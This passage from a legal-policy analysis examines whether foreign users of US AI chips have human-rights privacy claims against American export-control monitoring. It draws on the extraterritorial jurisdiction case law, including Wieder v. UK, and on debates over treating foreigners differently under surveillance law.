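The Court also suggested in Banković that the Convention worked mainly within the combined territory of its member states, which lawyers call its legal space. Wilde explains that the same logic could apply to other treaties, so that a state would owe a treaty's rights abroad only in countries that had also joined the treaty. That limit would exclude the student, because Malaysia has not joined the ICCPR. But the International Court of Justice applied the ICCPR in the Palestinian territories when, leaving aside the occupier's own claim to control, they did not belong to any state that had joined it. Wilde concludes that in doing so it necessarily rejected the limit.

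Ten years after Banković, the European Court partly retreated from that decision. Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died during the British occupation of Basra. Five died during operations by British patrols. The sixth, Baha Mousa, died after British soldiers beat him in a military prison, and the United Kingdom accepted that he had been within its jurisdiction. The Court held that all six had been within British jurisdiction, because Britain exercised authority and control over them through its soldiers. It also accepted that a state could owe some of the Convention's rights without owing them all.

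The Court relied on the fact that Britain had taken on "public powers" by assuming responsibility for security in south-east Iraq. It did not hold that killing someone always amounts to control over them. Milanovic regards this limit as arbitrary. A person shot dead by a British patrol in Basra would be within British jurisdiction, but a person killed by a British missile in a country where Britain had no such responsibility might not be.

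Neither test was designed for surveillance. An agency can read a person's messages without controlling the country she lives in or touching her. Courts could apply the first test to smaller areas, and they have already applied it to prisons and ships. Milanovic objects that once the area is as small as a house, the test is really about control of the person inside. The second test is hard to limit. If arresting someone counts as control over her, then killing her presumably does too, and perhaps so does destroying her property or reading her email. In Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom (2023), the European Court avoided this problem by focusing on where the interference took place.

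### Respect everywhere, protection where a state has control

Milanovic's solution is to separate two duties that Article 2(1) mentions together. The duty to respect rights requires a state to keep its own officials from violating them. The duty to ensure rights also requires it to protect people from others, for example by regulating companies or investigating crimes. He argues that the duty to respect should apply everywhere, and the duty to ensure only where a state controls the territory.

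The split is practical, because the United States would need inspectors and courts in Malaysia to protect people there from Malaysian companies. It needs only to control its own staff to avoid violating those people's rights itself, and it can do that from Washington. Milanovic reconciles this split with the treaty's text by reading "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" as limiting only the duty to ensure rights.

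He tests the theory on Angela Merkel, who was the German chancellor when reports emerged in 2013 that the United States had spied on her phone. Suppose first that she is in New York to visit the United Nations and a CIA agent searches her hotel room. The ICCPR protects her even on the American reading, because she is on US territory. Then suppose she is back in Berlin. Milanovic imagines ten things American agents might do to her there, from the most physical to the least:

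- overpower her bodyguard and search her by force;
- break into her flat and plant cameras and microphones;
- take her phone for a moment and put a tracker in it;
- break into her office and copy files from her computer;
- watch and listen to her from a distance;
- watch her home in the same way;
- hack her phone or computer remotely;
- intercept her calls and emails on their way;
- collect only the records of whom she contacted and when;
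- obtain her personal information from British intelligence, then store and process it.

The forced search is the only case in which anyone touches her, and control over a person clearly covers it. It would be odd to stop there, because agents who broke into her office to copy her files, or stole them over the internet, would then owe her nothing, even if they learned far more about her than the agent who went through her pockets. Milanovic finds no principled place to draw a line among the remaining cases. On his theory, the duty to respect her privacy applies in all ten, and the question becomes whether the United States had a good enough reason to intrude.

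The last case most resembles compute monitoring. If BIS learns a foreign user's name, it will probably be from an exporter, and no American official will have been near her.

The main objection is that if the duty to respect has no territorial limit, the jurisdiction requirement would exclude very few complaints. The drafters put limiting words into both treaties, but most serious complaints about what states do abroad concern killing, detention and spying, which all fall under that duty. Almost anyone in the world could in principle bring a claim against almost any state, and courts would have to judge the merits of claims about air strikes and intelligence operations. Judges reluctant to do that would look for another way to avoid the cases.

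The wording also makes Milanovic's reading harder to accept. In the ICCPR, the phrase about territory follows "to respect and to ensure", and nothing in the grammar attaches it to only one of the verbs. The American Convention on Human Rights, adopted three years later in 1969, separates the verbs, so that its parties undertake to respect rights and to ensure them to everyone subject to their jurisdiction. The ECHR poses a different problem, because Article 1 is headed "Obligation to respect human rights" and its text contains the word "jurisdiction".

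Milanovic replies that a test based on control over a person, applied consistently, leads to the same result, and that his version at least makes that result predictable. Jurisdiction would still limit the duties that burden states most. He also expects courts to be flexible when they judge the merits of conduct abroad, but warns that if they are too flexible, they may approve what governments already do, and the privacy campaigners who wanted the treaty to apply will have gained little. He does not claim that courts have adopted his theory.

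Milanovic's view avoids demanding the impossible of states, because any state can restrain its own officials, but it removes most of the limit on who may hold a state to account. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which of these purposes jurisdiction is meant to serve. Van Schaack takes a middle position, that a state's duties abroad should grow with its control over the territory, the person or the transaction, and that the duty to respect rights should require the least control.

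### What the student in Malaysia could claim

On the American reading of the ICCPR, she has no claim because she is outside US territory. The treaty would protect her if she rented the same eight chips while attending a conference in California. Her nationality is irrelevant, since an American renting them in Kuala Lumpur would have no claim either.

The foreign user cannot rely on control of an area as the basis for treaty obligations, because the United States claims authority over the chips in the Malaysian data centre but does not govern the building or the city around it.

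The student could argue that the United States controls her in the sense the Human Rights Committee gives to control of a person. She is not a prisoner, but she could compare herself to the pensioners in Senegal. Only BIS can grant a US export licence, just as only France could change its pension law, and both decisions affect people abroad. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the pensioners were claiming money from France under French law, whereas the student has never had any dealings with the United States. Van Schaack notes that courts and treaty bodies have generally refused to hold that a state owes rights to everyone its decisions affect, and gives a cut in foreign aid as an example of an effect that is not enough.

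Her complaint about data collection would therefore be stronger than her complaint about a chip shortage. If a licensing delay leaves the reseller short of chips, her loss seems similar to a loss of aid. If BIS obtains and keeps her passport details, the United States is acting on her in particular, and Amnesty's idea of control over the thing a right protects begins to apply. Amnesty was writing about intercepted communications, so she would still have to persuade a court to extend the idea to customer records.

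Milanovic's theory is the most favourable to her. The United States would have to respect her privacy in Malaysia as it does at home, and BIS would have to justify any information it took about her. But in her case the reseller copies the passport. If a US rule requires this, she can fairly call it an American interference carried out by a private firm. However, BIS does not mention identity documents in its summary of the November rule, and the reseller may be acting out of caution. She would then be complaining that the United States failed to restrain a private company, and on Milanovic's theory that duty falls on the state that controls the territory, which is Malaysia. She could answer that the reseller is cautious because BIS threatens its supply of chips. None of the leading cases settles whether such a threat is enough to make the United States responsible. In the meantime, a vague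 US rule may lead resellers to ask more questions while making it harder to hold the United States responsible for those questions.

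## Where does the interference occur when only the data crosses the border?

The older cases depend on a state's control of a place or a person abroad, so they are hard to apply to the student in Malaysia. But even if she never leaves Kuala Lumpur, officials in another country can store and search her details. In Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom, decided on 12 September 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state that intercepts and examines communications at home is acting on its own territory, and so owes privacy even to people who live abroad. The judgment is about spying and applies the ECHR, which does not bind the United States, but its reasoning still matters to foreign users because compute monitoring can send their data to another country.

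### Two complaints from outside Britain

Joshua Wieder, an American living in Florida, had worked in IT for commercial data centres and news organisations. Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian living in Berlin, researched privacy and security. Neither lived in Britain, but their messages could easily have passed through it. Networks break a message into packets and send each by the quickest and cheapest route, so an email between two people in Berlin may travel through a British cable. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, indicated that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was collecting huge volumes of this traffic.

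Both men complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against Britain's intelligence agencies. They were among more than 600 people who did so through a campaign to help the public find out whether the agencies had spied on them unlawfully. The campaign's organiser describes it in Privacy International's *(Still) Challenging mass interception from outside the UK*. In May 2016 the tribunal accepted that the two men's work might put them at risk of interception, but it refused to examine their claims under the Convention. It reasoned that a state's duties were mainly territorial, and that none of the recognised exceptions covered people abroad whose messages merely passed through Britain.

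The British government defended that refusal in Strasbourg. It argued that an interference with private life happens to a person, and so happens where the person is. It said GCHQ did not fully control even the messages, since they still went on to their recipients, let alone the people who wrote them. The government also argued that foreigners had some protection, because they could complain to the tribunal that an agency had broken Britain's own surveillance laws, and the same judicial oversight applied whether the target was in Britain or abroad. It accused the two men of reviving the argument the Court had rejected in Banković, that a state owes Convention rights to anyone its actions harm.

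The applicants answered with the example of a British resident who goes abroad briefly. Suppose GCHQ intercepts her email while she is away and analyses it after she returns. Under the government's argument, the Convention would cover the analysis but not the interception, although the same agency did both in Britain.

### Searching an empty house

The Court sided with the applicants, comparing messages to other things that people leave behind when they travel. If the police search a house in Manchester while its owner is in Portugal, the search clearly takes place in the United Kingdom. The Court had also held in earlier cases that a state interferes with property where the property is, even if the owner is elsewhere. It accepted that some parts of private life, such as physical integrity, are hard to separate from a person's body, but said this was not true of all of them.

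The Court then applied the comparison to bulk interception, which it divides into four stages. An agency intercepts and briefly keeps a large volume of communications, searches them with selectors such as an email address, has analysts examine what the search finds, and keeps, uses or shares the results. The interference "clearly takes place where those communications are intercepted, searched, examined and used", according to the passage quoted in Brick Court Chambers' *UK’s secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023). As far as the Court knew, British agencies did all of this in Britain. The two men were therefore within Britain's ordinary territorial jurisdiction, and the Court did not have to decide whether spying on people abroad also amounts to control over them.

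The remaining issues were easier, because Britain had conceded that its old interception system was unlawful. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the Court's most important cases, had found three faults with that system. Nobody independent of the government approved the warrants, warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors, and agencies could search for a particular individual without prior internal approval. In *Wieder*, the Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. The applicants asked for no damages and received €33,155 in costs. The Court also struck out their complaints about intelligence Britain received from foreign agencies, so it did not decide whether the same reasoning covers data collected by another country.

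The judgment is the first to establish a state's jurisdiction over the bulk interception of messages of people abroad. Tzanou (2023), in *Bulk transborder surveillance, foreign nationals and the application of ECHR rights*, welcomes that result but calls the reasoning a "technical circumvention". The Court spent only nine paragraphs on jurisdiction, and it distinguished the privacy of the people who send and receive messages from the privacy of "the communications themselves". Tzanou finds this distinction artificial, since messages are private only because of the people involved in them. She would have preferred the Court to say plainly that states must respect fundamental rights whenever they spy across borders.

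She is right about the distinction, but the result does not depend on it. A house has no privacy of its own either, and a search of it still takes place at the house. The more serious weakness is that protection depends on where an agency puts its equipment and staff. If GCHQ tapped a cable in a partner country and its analysts worked there too, the Court's reasoning would no longer place the interference in Britain, and the applicants would again have to argue about control. But relying on territory let the Court help the two men without overturning Banković, which makes the judgment easier for cautious judges to follow.

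Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers appeared for the applicants, expects the decision to matter for military operations that a state conducts remotely from its own territory. This seems optimistic, because a drone pilot in Lincolnshire acts in Britain but the missile kills someone abroad, and the Court gave physical integrity as its example of something hard to separate from the person.

### A French hack in more than 120 countries

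The Court soon faced a harder case, over a French police operation against EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that clandestine dealers sold, largely to criminals. Investigators found that the phones exchanged data with a server in Roubaix, in northern France. With a French judge's permission, they used the server to plant spyware on the phones. The operation covered 39,571 devices between April and July 2020. At the end of its first month, it was collecting data from 31,477 phones in 121 countries, and only 380 of those phones were in France. French authorities passed the British users' data to the United Kingdom, where prosecutors used it against two British men, A.L. and E.J., who then complained to the Court about France.

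In the European Court of Human Rights' *A.L. contre la France et E.J. contre la France* (2024), France argued that the applicants' data had passed through or sat on a server in France only by chance. It said it had not investigated them and held only raw data under pseudonyms. It also argued that the Convention protects persons, and that the data became personal only when British detectives worked out whose it was. The Court started from Wieder and first asked whether the acts had taken place in France. It noted that French investigators had carried out the hack under the authority of magistrates in Lille.

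So the Court applied the same method to hacking by police as to bulk interception by spies, even though the spyware ran on phones abroad. But it declared the two men's applications inadmissible, as it announced in *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024), and so never decided whether the hack was lawful. The men had not asked a French court to annul the British request for the data, which they could have done on the same terms as a suspect in France, according to *Flash News CEDH No 7 24*, a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts. Someone abroad who relies on Wieder may therefore have to hire a lawyer in the country that took the data before going to Strasbourg.

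The phone's location still matters for other legal purposes. In June 2025 France's supreme court ruled that an EU state conducting a digital investigation must formally notify another member state when it intercepts data there, Computer Weekly reported. The same hack can therefore count as a French act in a user's privacy complaint and as an interception in Germany if Germany wants to object.

### Germany's duty follows its officials

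Three years before Wieder, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on foreign surveillance without having to decide where the interference took place. Journalists had challenged the law under which the Federal Intelligence Service monitored foreigners' telecommunications abroad. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires all German state authorities to respect fundamental rights. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that this duty extends beyond German territory, and that the rights to private telecommunications and a free press protect foreigners in other countries. The court found that the surveillance violated both rights, as Etteldorf (2020) explains in *Federal Constitutional Court upholds journalists’ complaint*. The court also examined how the service passed data to foreign agencies and cooperated with them.

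On this approach, the Basic Law would still bind German agents if they moved their equipment to Malaysia, tapped a cable and read the traffic there. But the court said that a right may give less protection abroad than in Germany, and it applied these two rights to foreigners abroad as defences against interference by the German state. Germany would have to justify spying on the student, but the ruling does not require it to protect her from snooping by a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The court's position is close to Milanovic's view that the duty to respect rights applies everywhere.

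Tzanou presents the German judgment as the model Strasbourg should have followed. That would be harder than she suggests, because the ECHR mentions jurisdiction and the Strasbourg judges have to give the word some effect, whereas Article 1(3) of the German Basic Law does not mention it. The German judgment also binds only German authorities. American courts start from almost the opposite position to the German court. Tzanou quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the US Constitution's protection of foreigners abroad against searches is minimal, if it exists at all.

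### Four routes for a user's data

No court had ruled on compute monitoring by early December 2026, so the analysis below applies these cases by analogy. In the table, a "strong case" means a strong argument that the state has jurisdiction over the interference and so owes the user a duty of privacy. The state may still have a good justification for the interference. Against the United States, the argument must also rest on a treaty other than the ECHR.

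| Route | Who handles the data, and where | Case on Wieder's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A report filed with BIS | US officials in Washington | Strong |
| Records an operator keeps abroad and never sends | A private firm in the host country | Weak against the United States |
| Location signals from a chip to a company's server | A private firm, wherever its server is | Weak while the checks are voluntary; open if a law requires them |
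| Interception by an intelligence agency | The agency, at the cable and in its offices | Strong if it works at home; open if it collects abroad |

The January 2026 conditions already provide for such a report, which would name the translation start-up if it planned to rent H200s in Shenzhen. Officials in Washington would receive the name, store it, and perhaps compare it with other files. Under Wieder's reasoning, the start-up's location in Singapore makes no difference. France's argument about pseudonyms would not help the United States, because the list is meant to identify users.

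The start-up's case is also weaker because it is a company and because its name and ownership are much less private than the emails in Wieder. A report that also named its founders and described their unpublished work would make a stronger case. The United States also reads the ICCPR as protecting only people on US territory, so having a file there is not enough. Under that reading, the treaty wouldn't protect the student even if the FBI searched a flat she owned in New York while she was at home in Kuala Lumpur. The Human Rights Committee would probably find the comparison with the empty house more persuasive.

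When the student's reseller copies her passport and keeps the copy, everything happens in Malaysia. American officials do not collect, search or use it. If a US rule did require the copy, the European Court of Human Rights' case law would give her some support for holding the United States responsible. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), the Court treated storage by a private messaging company as an interference by Russia, because Russian law required it. But that reasoning only addresses who is responsible for the interference. To decide where it occurred, the Court in Wieder looked at where the agencies handled the messages, and by that test the interference with the student's data occurs in Kuala Lumpur, where the reseller holds the copy. She would have to rely on the older argument that the United States controls her, or her data, from a distance.

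Her position changes if BIS asks for the record. Once an official in Washington opens it, the record is in the same position as a report. An American official who read it in the reseller's office would be a harder case, because the examination would take place in Malaysia. The reseller's nationality may matter too. Tzanou notes that the US CLOUD Act requires service providers to meet their duties to disclose customer records in their possession or control, even when the records are outside the United States. A student who moves to an American cloud company because it can get chips more readily may therefore put her records within easier reach of the US government, even if the company stores them in Johor.

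Location signals are the least personal of the four. A chip at the crop forecaster's data centre near Campinas answers a message from a server, and the company running the server learns roughly where the chip is. Nvidia's version is optional, so for now a private company checks hardware with the operator's agreement, and no state has to be involved. Even if the Chip Security Act passed and made such checks compulsory, the signal alone would not show who was using the chip. France's argument that data is not personal until somebody connects it with a person is much more convincing here than it was for EncroChat, where the police collected messages and photographs. That argument would be weaker if the chip's records also showed which customer had rented it, or if only one customer used the site. If a company had to send those combined records to BIS, the case would be nearly as strong as it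 is for the report.

Interception is the situation closest to Wieder. The student uploads recordings of Iban speakers to the rented chips and downloads the results, and an intelligence agency could copy that traffic in transit. If GCHQ does this in Britain, Wieder applies directly and the Convention protects her. Malaysia is not a party to the Convention, but neither is the United States, and the applicant in Wieder was an American in Florida. If the US National Security Agency copies the traffic from a cable in the United States, the same reasoning holds, but she cannot take the United States to the Strasbourg court.

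An agency might instead tap a cable near Singapore and send the traffic home for analysis. The Court did not have to consider this, because all four stages of the British system took place in Britain. Its comparison with the house search suggests that the later stages would fall within the agency's home territory, but the first might not. A court could find this division artificial and treat the whole operation as one interference, or it could leave the first stage unprotected. The question would not arise under the German approach.

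The student would also have to show that the interception might affect her. The European Court asks whether she belongs to a group that the system could affect and whether her own situation puts her at risk. She need not prove that an agency read her messages, which she could almost never do. The British tribunal had already accepted that Wieder and Guarnieri were at risk because of their work, and the government did not dispute it. A student of Bornean speech may find this harder to show, although sharing a data centre with a company that interests an intelligence agency could help her.

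### When the Convention would bind a European state

European governments that copied the American controls could not avoid the European Court of Human Rights in the same way. The Netherlands, for example, already restricts exports of the machines that make advanced chips. If it also required data centres abroad to report their customers to the Dutch government, and officials stored and searched those reports in the Netherlands, a customer in Malaysia or Brazil would have a strong argument that the Netherlands owed her privacy under Article 8. The Netherlands could try to justify the system on grounds of national security. If the Netherlands only required data centres abroad to keep the records, the customer would face the same problem with location as she does with the United States.

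A European state could also receive the data from Washington. Suppose BIS sent Britain a list of customers it suspected of acting for Chinese companies, and British officials added the names to a database. The closest authority is again Big Brother Watch, which covered intelligence that Britain obtained from the United States. The European Court of Human Rights examined the British rules on requesting and handling such material because, it reasoned, states could otherwise avoid the Convention by asking countries outside it for what they wanted. It found the rules adequate. They required the agencies to treat communications obtained from a foreign government like those they had intercepted themselves, and the agencies normally kept them for no more than two years.

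Britain might handle a list of data centre customers under looser rules than intercepted communications. The Court has also never decided whether a person abroad can complain when a European state receives her data from the United States, since it struck that issue out of Wieder. Its reasoning points towards allowing the complaint, because British officials would be storing and searching the list in Britain. Britain would have to justify that use, but would not normally be responsible for how BIS got the names.

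## May a state protect foreigners less than its own citizens?

Even if a court accepted that the United States owes the student in Malaysia some privacy, American officials could argue that they owe her less than they owe an American. Many people would agree. *We Only Spy on Foreigners* (Lubin, 2018) cites a 2015 poll of about 15,000 people in 13 countries, in which 26 per cent supported government monitoring of their own country's citizens and 45 per cent supported monitoring of foreigners. Among Americans, the figures were 20 and 50 per cent.

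### Rights without passports

One argument for equal treatment is that if privacy lets people run their own lives without officials watching them, a Malaysian needs it as much as an American does. Milanovic adds that most people acquire their citizenship by accident of birth, which is a poor reason to give one person a basic right and deny it to another. Making rights depend on citizenship is also dangerous because governments can take citizenship away, as Nazi Germany did to German Jews in 1935.

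The usual argument for protecting foreigners less is that a government gets its authority from the people it governs and owes them rights in return, which leaves out foreigners abroad. Milanovic replies that American law does not follow this theory. Foreign tourists and people living illegally in New York have constitutional rights, although neither group votes. One of the main US surveillance laws bars the government from targeting anyone known to be in the United States, or American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. It therefore protects an American who has lived in France for thirty years and never votes, but not her French neighbour.

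A review group appointed by President Obama defended the extra protection for Americans as a safeguard for self-government. The argument is stronger than Milanovic acknowledges. A government that reads its opponents' email can use what it learns to stay in power, and foreigners abroad rarely oppose it in elections. This danger justifies strong safeguards at home, but it doesn't follow that foreigners should have weak ones.

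The main legal authority for equality is Article 26 of the ICCPR, which entitles all persons "without any discrimination to the equal protection of the law". Its list of forbidden grounds doesn't mention nationality, but it ends with "other status", which the Human Rights Committee held to include nationality in Gueye, the case of the Senegalese pensioners. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, went further in 2014, writing that states must give nationals and non-nationals the same privacy protection, both inside and outside their jurisdiction.

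Article 26 still allows distinctions that, in the Committee's view, have reasonable and objective criteria and a legitimate purpose. The European Court of Human Rights is stricter about nationality. After Austria refused a welfare benefit to a Turkish worker, the court said in Gaygusuz v. Austria (1996) that only "very weighty reasons" could justify a difference in treatment based on nationality alone. The United States prefers a test that is easier for governments to meet. When it ratified the ICCPR in 1992, it recorded its understanding that a distinction was permissible if it was at least rationally related to a legitimate government objective.

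After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain allowed its government to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, but not British ones. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government in 2004. The court reasoned that British citizens could pose the same threat, so detaining only foreigners was irrational and discriminatory.

Under these authorities, nationality is a weak reason for giving someone less privacy. They give less guidance on location, and Milanovic accepts that a state may sometimes treat people differently depending on where they are or what type of surveillance it uses.

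### Lubin's case for some difference

Lubin also rejects nationality as a criterion. He thinks a foreigner in Britain should have the same protection as a British citizen. But he would let states protect people abroad somewhat less, for three practical reasons.

He takes the first from the British government, which compared investigating a suspect in Birmingham with investigating one in Cairo. In Birmingham the authorities can interview the suspect's acquaintances, order a bank to hand over records, watch street cameras and make an arrest. In Cairo they can do none of this without Egypt's consent. They therefore have fewer alternatives to interception and can more easily show that it is necessary.

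Lubin's second reason is technical. A government knows its own communications networks and can order the companies that run them to provide access. Abroad, an agency may need years to map the networks and find a way in, and it cannot switch that access on and off with each warrant. The third reason is that a government can usually do more harm to people within its reach, because it can detain or deport them. Lubin is cautious about this reason, since people travel and intelligence agencies share what they collect.

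He also sets limits that many governments would dislike. If an agency were unsure where the people communicating were, it would have to apply the stricter domestic rules. Independent bodies would oversee foreign and domestic surveillance in the same way. Foreigners might get more protection than citizens in some respects. For example, a state might have to translate its surveillance laws, because it cannot expect people abroad to find them or read the language.

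Lubin's most controversial claim is that human rights groups harm foreigners by insisting on full equality. He argues that governments ignore a standard they consider unworkable, which leaves foreigners with few protections or none. If the groups conceded that some differences in treatment were legitimate, intelligence agencies might resume negotiations over the rest.

Later events partly support Lubin. In September 2018, in its first judgment in Big Brother Watch, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint that Britain's interception system discriminated against people abroad. It said any difference in treatment depended on location rather than nationality, and accepted that Britain could investigate people at home in ways it could not elsewhere. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court also allowed for weaker protection abroad. But foreigners won protection in Germany, and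 later in Wieder, because people went to court and insisted that foreigners had rights. The judges could settle on less than full equality without campaigners proposing it. Lubin's concession is also risky, because the agencies know best how difficult their work abroad is and have reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Lubin wrote about interception, and his reasons fit compute monitoring less well. BIS has less power over a data centre in Johor than over one in Texas, which may justify asking the Johor operator for more information before it gets any chips. But the student gives her name on a form, so nobody has to break into a network to learn it. The third reason barely applies, because the harm she has most cause to fear is losing her compute, and the United States can cause that from Washington. And if her file reaches Washington, officials can protect it as easily as an American's. Lubin's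 argument may therefore justify asking foreign users for more information, but it gives little reason to protect that information less.

### Is access to a chip a privilege?

Defenders of the controls can also argue that nobody has a right to an American chip. The United States could ban AI chip exports entirely, so it may surely allow them on conditions. Customers who rent the chips accept those conditions, and those who dislike them can go elsewhere. This argument is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to be supplied. It also explains why a government may restrict sales to a group of foreign companies without first proving that each one is dangerous.

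This answer is weaker against someone who objects to a particular condition. In 1892 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the complaint of a policeman who had lost his job over political activity, saying he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". The US Supreme Court later moved away from that view, holding that the government may not use a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether, to make people give up their constitutional rights. The student probably cannot invoke those cases from Malaysia, but the Human Rights Committee reasons similarly about Article 26. The ICCPR contains no right to a military pension, but under Gueye a state that pays one may not discriminate in doing so.

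The argument from acceptance also assumes that users know the conditions and can refuse them. The Brazilian crop forecaster may have a contract with a local operator that mentions neither the make of the chips nor the US government. It can hardly have accepted American terms without knowing they apply. Operators could solve this part of the problem cheaply by telling customers about the terms when they sign up.

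Refusing is harder for some users than for others. The student might manage with her university's computers or an older graphics card. A company training a large model has few alternatives, because few advanced chips fall outside the US rules. Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious Chinese option, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could breach US export controls. The United States cannot rely heavily on customers' freedom to use other chips if it also discourages them from doing so.

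The rule also makes operators check users it is not aimed at. Airline passengers are in a similar position, since nearly all of them go through security without being a threat. They accept the search because it is brief and makes their flight safer. The student benefits too if the controls prevent cyber-attacks, some of which might hit Malaysia. But the airport search ends when staff return the bag. A check on the student is much easier to defend if it also ends once the reseller has ruled her out as a front for a Chinese company than if it leaves a copy of her passport on file for five years.

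### The right to share in scientific progress

Foreign users may even have a claim to the technology itself. Article 15 of the ICCPR's companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", as well as the value of international cooperation in science. The covenant has no general clause limiting its rights to people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, and Article 2 commits states to work towards these rights partly through international assistance. The right to benefit from science should favour projects like the student's speech recogniser, because few companies would build one for a language with as few speakers as Iban.

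This claim is weak against the United States, however, which signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. A state that has only signed a treaty must avoid defeating its object and purpose, a much weaker duty than having to supply chips. Malaysia and Singapore have not joined the covenant. Brazil has, so the crop forecaster's customers could appeal to Article 15 against their own government, but that government does not control the supply of chips.

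The content of the right is also limited. States have to realise it progressively, within their available resources, and may restrict it by law to promote the general welfare. A right to benefit from science is not a right to a particular product, especially one with military uses. The right matters here mainly in weighing the burdens of the controls. If a licensing delay holds up useful research, the researcher loses something that most governments have recognised as a right, not merely a favour from the supplier. A European government that copied the American rule would have to take the right more seriously, because European states have generally ratified the covenant.

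### Sorting companies by headquarters

The BIS remote access rule sorts customers by where their company is headquartered, not by citizenship. The security argument for this test is that a parent company in Shenzhen can give orders to its subsidiary in Singapore, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

The test is imprecise because it covers the translation start-up, which may be harmless, and a company could avoid it by moving its real headquarters out of China while keeping the same staff and customers. But BIS has softened it with a high threshold, case-by-case review of licence applications and the exemption for recommender systems.

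BIS wants to keep large amounts of compute from companies that China or another arms-embargoed state could direct, and a customer's headquarters matters for that purpose. Sorting customers by headquarters would therefore probably pass both the Human Rights Committee's test and the easier American one. If the rule had the broader aim of stopping anyone from using AI for cyber-attacks, the distinction would be as irrational as detaining only foreign suspects was in the British case, because an American company can misuse chips too.

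The start-up would also struggle to find a treaty that protects it, because the ICCPR gives rights only to individuals. The convention against racial discrimination, which the United States has ratified, forbids discrimination based on national origin. But in 2021 the International Court of Justice held, in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates, that "national origin" does not include current nationality and that the convention does not protect companies. The start-up's Singaporean founders could complain as individuals, but the rule affects them because of who owns most of their company rather than any personal characteristic.

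Exempting American-owned data centres from the five-country licence requirement is harder to justify when a Dutch-owned data centre next door in Johor still has to apply. BIS can point to its greater power over American companies. Lubin makes a similar allowance when he says that Britain should normally treat a British charity's German office like its London office, because the authorities have ordinary ways to investigate an organisation based in Britain.

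American ownership does not guarantee honesty, though. US prosecutors' allegations about dummy servers concern men linked to Super Micro, a California company. The prosecution does support BIS's point about enforcement, but a Dutch operator could offer much of the same assurance by agreeing to American inspections and penalties. If BIS will not consider such an offer, the exemption starts to look like commercial favouritism. That would be a matter for trade law more than human rights law, because the exemption depends on who owns the data centre, and Malaysians and Americans can rent from it on the same terms.

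The rule could lead to real discrimination if operators take shortcuts. The ownership checks that BIS requires are about location, but a passport or a surname is easier to check. For example, a reseller might turn away the founder of an independent company in Kuala Lumpur because she is a Chinese citizen. The rule doesn't require this, but the reseller may do it out of fear of BIS. The 2017 intelligence law adds to the temptation because it applies to Chinese citizens as well as organisations, though a legal duty shared by more than a billion people is almost no evidence that any one of them is working for the state. BIS could discourage such refusals by telling operators that a customer's nationality is not in itself a warning sign.

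The January conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require exporters to give BIS a list of remote users, which is also not based on nationality. The list could include a Malaysian researcher living in Shanghai but would not include a Chinese researcher living in Kuala Lumpur.

The customer identification scheme that BIS proposed in 2024 does depend on nationality, because it would exempt Americans. If the student shared a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur with an American, and both rented eight chips from the same reseller for the same project, only the student would have to prove her identity. Location could not explain the difference, so Lubin's reasons would not justify it. BIS would have to show why an American could not front for a Chinese company just as easily.

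## What did PPD-28 promise foreigners, and does it cover export-control records?

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) on 17 January 2014, seven months after newspapers began publishing the documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Under the directive, American agencies had to take foreigners' privacy into account when gathering signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications, such as emails, and other electronic signals. Until then, the rules on what agencies could keep and pass on had mainly protected Americans. Executive Order 14086 replaced most of PPD-28 in 2022 and added to its safeguards. But neither document covers the customer records that data centres and exporters give to BIS, which could include the passport details of the student in Malaysia.

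### The 2014 directive

PPD-28 recognised that all people, whatever their nationality or place of residence, have legitimate privacy interests in the handling of their personal information. It also set rules for data that agencies had already collected.

Some of those rules concerned bulk collection, in which an agency gathers data without first selecting a target. The directive let agencies continue bulk collection but allowed them to use the data only against espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, threats to American or allied personnel, and international crime connected with any of these, including sanctions evasion. For example, an analyst could not search a bulk store for the student's emails to learn about Malaysian university funding, although the emails could still be in the store. The limits did not apply to data an agency acquired temporarily to help it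 find a target.

The larger change was to retention and dissemination. An agency could keep a foreigner's personal information or pass it on only if the rules would let it do the same with comparable information about an American. If nobody had decided whether an intercepted message met that standard, the agency had to delete it within five years, unless the Director of National Intelligence found that national security required keeping it longer.

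This made the treatment of Americans and foreigners more equal after collection, but not before it. Under PPD-28, the government still generally needs a court order naming a particular American before it can target that person's communications, but it needs no such order for a foreigner abroad.

### The order that replaced it

President Biden revoked most of the directive on 7 October 2022. The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) kept only sections 3 and 6 and a classified annex. Section 3 requires senior officials to weigh the value of intelligence operations against their risks, such as the diplomatic damage if an ally discovers that the United States is tapping its leader's phone. Section 6 contains general provisions. The revoked sections contained the safeguards for ordinary foreigners. Biden put new versions of those safeguards in the White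 House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which he signed the same day.

The order allows agencies to collect signals intelligence only for one or more of twelve legitimate objectives. Several could justify an investigation into chip smuggling, including protection against foreign military capabilities, weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks. The President can add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. The order also forbids collection meant to suppress criticism or dissent, or to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, race, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or religion, a list that does not include nationality.

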